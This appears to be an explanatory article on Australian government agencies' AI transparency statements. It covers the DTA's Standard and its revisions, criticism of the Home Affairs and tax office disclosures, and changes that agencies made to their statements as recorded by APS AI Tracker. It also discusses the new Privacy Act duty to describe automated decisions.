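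The OAIC recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, including simple calculators, and list the decisions they use it for. It considers that the Freedom of Information Act already requires disclosure, but acknowledges that its own guidelines did not say so. In its response to the OAIC's proposed new guidelines, the Department of Education supported transparency but asked the OAIC to keep the extra administrative work well targeted.

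### Criticism of the Home Affairs and tax statements

Critics complained about the lack of detail within weeks of the deadline. In March 2025 Information Age reported that the Department of Home Affairs used AI to predict risks in visa programs, but that its statement did not specify which systems it used. The department had tools for prioritising a backlog of migration cases that depended on a person's character. It also used computerised decision-making to bar some visa holders from studying sensitive technologies. Readers could not tell whether either involved AI. Documents released under freedom of information law had already confirmed that the department used AI to look for signs of fraud in visa applicants' papers.

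Lucy Poole, replying for the DTA, said agencies only had to provide an overview. That was a fair description of the Standard, but it did not help a visa applicant who wanted to know whether AI had been used in their case.

The same article criticised the tax office, which was running or developing 43 AI models, for describing only broadly what AI did. Nicole Kelly, who founded the tax software company TaxTank, said the DTA should have required more detail. She wanted to know whether the office used AI on the large amounts of data it matches with other agencies and private companies. Poole's reply also applied to this criticism.

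The tax office's statement went beyond an overview and gave specific examples. It explains that AI compares the amounts in an online tax return with those of similar taxpayers and with earlier years, then prompts the person to check anything unusual. Another system scores every account on the government's digital identity service for signs of identity theft, and investigators decide whether to suspend an account. A third example covers image and video editing. The office also gave the usage pattern and domain for each example, which the Standard did not require.

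The tax office's three examples leave most of the 43 models unexplained, and none covers the data matching Kelly asked about. The office also listed decision making among its usage patterns but did not apply that label to any of the examples, so a taxpayer could learn that AI supported some decisions but not which ones.

Pan and colleagues do not regard this lack of detail as a failure of the scheme. They argue that the statements exist mainly to show that agencies have taken responsibility for AI and set limits on it, while critics read them as if they were meant for technical audits. They say checking whether a system works properly requires other mechanisms. This is a reasonable answer to demands for information about training data, which would hardly fit in a 500-word statement. It is less convincing for the Home Affairs statement, because a visa applicant does not need a technical audit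 to learn whether AI helps assess their application.

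## What the DTA changed, and how the statements changed

In February 2026 Weatherall and colleagues recommended changes to how the DTA publishes, checks and specifies AI transparency statements. By late November the DTA had made some of these changes.

| Recommendation | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put all the statements, or links to them, in one place | The DTA publishes a list of links |
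| Consider consequences for agencies that do not comply | The Standard sets no penalty |
| Check that each statement is minimally informative | The DTA does not validate statements |
| Ask separately about public interaction, significant impact and automated decisions | Separate items on interaction and impact, none on automated decisions |
| Make agencies list the laws and policies they considered | The DTA dropped the item on legislation |
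| Describe individual AI uses in the statements | Still optional |

### The public list

The DTA lists mandatory and voluntary statements separately and links to them on the agencies' websites. It last updated the list on 26 March 2026, about six weeks after the evaluation appeared. The list may be older than that update, so the timing does not show that the evaluation prompted it. The researchers had also discussed missing statements with the DTA in November 2025.

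Anyone who finds the list can now reach a statement without searching the agency's website. But the DTA lists only bodies that have published one. An agency that is bound by the policy but has no statement would be missing, and so would a corporate entity that had chosen not to publish, so readers cannot use the list to tell who is breaking the policy.

The DTA periodically checks that the links work, but says it "does not validate or endorse individual statements". Weatherall and colleagues had proposed a fairly modest check of whether a statement made clear if the agency used AI, whether readers could contact the accountable official, and whether the descriptions were minimally informative. One member of their team had read all 110 statements, so the DTA could probably check the 94 mandatory ones. The researchers also suggested that the DTA could at least note which statements it considered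 deficient, but the list has no such notes.

The researchers also asked the DTA to reconsider which bodies the policy binds. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the DTA considers some of the 30 bodies on the researchers' list of missing statements to be out of scope. Version 2.0 of the policy kept the same scope, so corporate entities such as the National Disability Insurance Agency still have no duty to publish. At least one of the 30 bodies, the Repatriation Medical Authority, now has coverage because the Department of Veterans' Affairs extended its own statement to it in October 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*.

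### The current Standard

The 2024 Standard had eight required items, and the Digital Transformation Agency now has nine.

| Subject | 2024 Standard | Current Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the agency uses AI or is considering it | Why the agency uses AI or does not |
| Type of use | Usage patterns and domains | The same, as two items, for current use |
| The public | Uses in which people deal directly with AI, or AI significantly affects them, with no person in between | One item on direct interaction and one on significant impact, whether or not a person is involved |
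| Monitoring | How the agency monitors effectiveness | How it monitors and maintains systems throughout their life |
| Protection | How the agency identifies harm and protects the public | Safeguards for staff and the public |
| Legislation | Compliance with applicable laws | No item |
| AI policy | Compliance with each requirement | Overview of compliance |
| Contact | An email address for enquiries, required outside the eight items | Contact details for enquiries and for reporting AI safety concerns |
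| Date | Date of the latest update | Still required, but outside the nine items |

The change to the items about the public matters most. Under the 2024 wording, the hypothetical grants agency could leave its fraud model out of its answer. Now, even if an official makes every decision, the agency has to state whether AI may significantly affect the public and, if so, give a brief overview. An agency with nothing to report has to say so. The Treasury denied only uses "without human intervention", and a sentence like that would no longer answer either item.

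The DTA did not add the item the researchers wanted on decisions made without human involvement. It also removed the condition about human involvement from the other items, and nothing else had required agencies to address the point. An agency can now report that AI significantly affects benefit claimants without saying whether an official reviews the result. The agency's brief overview may well cover this, but it does not have to.

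In June 2026 the DTA's own statement still had the old combined sentence, according to APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency*. Further down, the DTA disclosed that it used AI to assess applications and make recommendations to a human decision maker, apparently for a panel of government suppliers. The combined sentence was accurate because a person makes the decision. Under the current wording, the DTA would have to consider whether the assessments significantly affect the applicants, if suppliers count as members of the public. The DTA also listed workplace productivity as a domain, although workplace productivity is a usage pattern in its own classification.

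The DTA dropped the item on legislation, against the researchers' advice that agencies name the laws they had considered. The practical loss is probably small, because agencies must still obey the same laws and the 2024 item only required them to say that they complied.

It is unclear when the DTA adopted the current wording, because its page gives no date. In an announcement about the December 2025 policy update, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) wrote that it had also "iterated" agencies' obligations under the Standard. But Weatherall and colleagues called the December edition "substantially equivalent" to the 2024 text and recommended separating interaction from impact, which the current wording already does. Either they overlooked the separation or the DTA added it later.

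Some evidence supports the earlier date. In a statement dated 22 January 2026, before the evaluation came out, the Department of Social Services separately denied that its AI use involved direct interaction with the public and that it had significant effects on individuals. It did not limit either denial to uses without human review. The department may have chosen this wording itself, but if it was following the Standard, the evaluation cannot have caused the change.

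### What version 2.0 of the AI policy requires

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025. It added duties for how agencies plan and control their use of AI, but most of the resulting records are internal. The table draws on the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement and *Strategy and oversight*.

| Duty | Due | Who must receive the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI transparency statement | Already in force | The public |
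| Strategic position on adopting AI | June 2026 | Staff |
| Named owner for each AI use in scope | December 2026 | The agency's accountable official |
| Use case register | December 2026 | The DTA, every six months |
| Impact assessment for each AI use in scope | December 2026 | The agency, which must report high-risk uses to the DTA |

Agencies must also train all staff, set up a process for handling AI incidents, and give staff and the public a way to report safety concerns. The Standard's new contact item supports this last duty, but the Standard does not specify how an agency must respond to a report.

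A use of AI is in scope if it meets any of the policy's criteria. According to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian technology workers, these cover uses that could cause more than insignificant harm if they fail or are misused, and uses that influence administrative decisions, affect the public without human review, or involve sensitive or classified data. Early experiments are exempt if they create no security or privacy risks.

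The fraud model at the hypothetical grants agency would be in scope because it influences decisions about payments. The agency would have to enter the model in its register, name an owner, and assess effects such as unfairness and loss of privacy before using it. APS Academy, the public service's training body, places the assessment in the design phase, when staff are still working out what the system needs to do. If the agency rated the model high-risk, it would also have to put a board or senior executive in charge and review the model every year. Grant applicants would have no right under the policy to see any of these records.

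Weatherall and colleagues write that agencies do not have to describe any of the new measures in their transparency statements. That is true of the contents of the registers and assessments, but agencies still have to give an overview of their compliance with the AI policy, which should at least tell readers whether a register exists. Social Services gave its overview in January 2026 as a table of the policy's requirements, its progress on each and the due dates.

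Agencies can choose to publish their registers. The researchers propose going further by adding a list of AI uses to the DTA's central list of statements, as some other countries do. The DTA will receive the registers twice a year, so it will already have much of the information. Agencies would probably have to withhold some of it, such as details that could help people evade a fraud check.

### How agencies revised their statements

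The DTA's list links only to the current version of each statement, so readers cannot see what an agency has removed. APS AI Tracker records these changes by saving a copy of every statement each day. Ben Swift created it on 11 November 2025 while watching the launch of the public service's AI plan, so the record omits the first nine months.

By 12 June 2026, APS AI Tracker had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements, or about four per statement. This count is a poor measure of transparency because it includes trivial edits. The Museum of Australian Democracy alone accounted for 31 revisions.

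AI models write the APS AI Tracker's summaries of changes, and some of the details are unreliable. Its page *Department of Social Services* reports that in July 2026 the department dropped a promise to set performance indicators for every use of AI, but the same page still lists that promise as a current commitment. Readers can check a summary where the tracker reproduces the old and new wording.

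In August 2025, Social Services described only trials of GovAI, a government platform for testing AI, and limited use of Microsoft Copilot. In January, the department more than doubled the length of its statement, listed what staff used AI for, such as preparing risk reports and transcribing parliamentary hearings, and named four tools. The text largely confirms the summary of this rewrite, but the summary treats all four tools as new. The APS AI Tracker copy of the August text already covers GovAI and one version of Copilot, so the only new names were Otter AI, which transcribes speech, and a second version of Copilot.

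Later summaries list further additions. In July the department disclosed that it transcribed telephone calls. In September it added software that produces machine-readable text from scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, which serves survivors of institutional child sexual abuse. Staff check the text against the original before making any decision. Applicants can now learn what the software does with their form and who checks the text, which is more than the Standard requires.

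The Department of Home Affairs replaced its February 2025 statement with one dated March 2026. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, the new statement named Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed predictive models for cargo and security. It also said that SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports, was the department's only AI system that dealt directly with the public. The tracker's summary mentions no visa system, so the new statement may not have addressed the complaints of March 2025.

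The tracker did not record the new Home Affairs statement until 28 August. If the department published it only then, its annual update was about six months late. But the tracker may have missed an earlier change while it was following the old PDF.

Some agencies removed useful information. According to the tracker's summary, in April 2026 the Department of Education deleted its examples of AI use, which included sorting correspondence and reviewing legal material. It also deleted a list of relevant laws and a commitment that people contacting the department would not deal with a chatbot.

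In October the department restored some detail. It named its tools, disclosed that it used AI for administrative support in recruitment, and wrote that it ran no AI service that interacted directly with the public. That last statement covers only the present, while the deleted commitment had also ruled out future chatbots. The department had previously said that it did not use AI for automated decision-making. It now said that it did not use AI "to make final decisions", which would allow AI to carry out earlier steps in a decision.

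The Australian Communications and Media Authority's statement became clearer about how its staff use AI but less clear about uses that could affect the public. Like the eSafety Commissioner, the agency used to write only that it "may employ" AI. In June 2026 it replaced this with a plain statement that staff were using generative AI, as the wording in APS AI Tracker's *Timeline* confirms. It had also said that it did not plan to use AI in services that the public might interact with or that might significantly affect them. It now says only that it does not currently deploy AI "in direct interactions with the public".

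When Austrade rewrote its statement, it disclosed that it used AI tools to monitor social media and other public digital channels. It also deleted a reference to machine learning models that searched trade data for new export opportunities. Readers cannot tell whether Austrade stopped using the models or just stopped mentioning them.

Geoscience Australia removed its contact point for AI enquiries in May 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*, and the tracker still found none in late October. The DTA has required a public contact since 2024, so the agency was not complying unless it had put the details somewhere the tracker missed. Its statement remained on the DTA's list during this time.

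In August, Veterans' Affairs, which publishes voluntarily, added that its tool for analysing the text of veterans' claims supported "presumptive liability" for some conditions, meaning that the department presumes they are linked to military service. It classified its AI only as analytics and workplace productivity, although this tool probably belonged under decision making as well.

### The Privacy Act duty

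From 10 December 2026, bodies bound by the Privacy Act must describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. Weatherall and colleagues trace this duty to the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. The Privacy Act covers most federal agencies, many private businesses, and corporate entities such as the National Disability Insurance Agency.

The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information about someone to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. It applies only if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. The agency must then state the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially contribute to.

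The duty applies whether or not the program counts as AI, so it could cover a fixed-rule system like Robodebt's income averaging. Agencies must also distinguish fully automated decisions from those in which a person takes part, as Weatherall and colleagues had wanted the DTA to require. The information commissioner can investigate breaches of the Privacy Act, but the DTA has no comparable process for checking the content of transparency statements.

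The Privacy Act will not replace the statements, because it does not cover AI that uses no personal information or plays little part in decisions about people. It also does not require agencies to name their systems, only to describe the kinds of decisions the systems are used for. A welfare claimant might learn from a privacy policy that a program helps calculate payments, but not which program it is or whether it uses AI.
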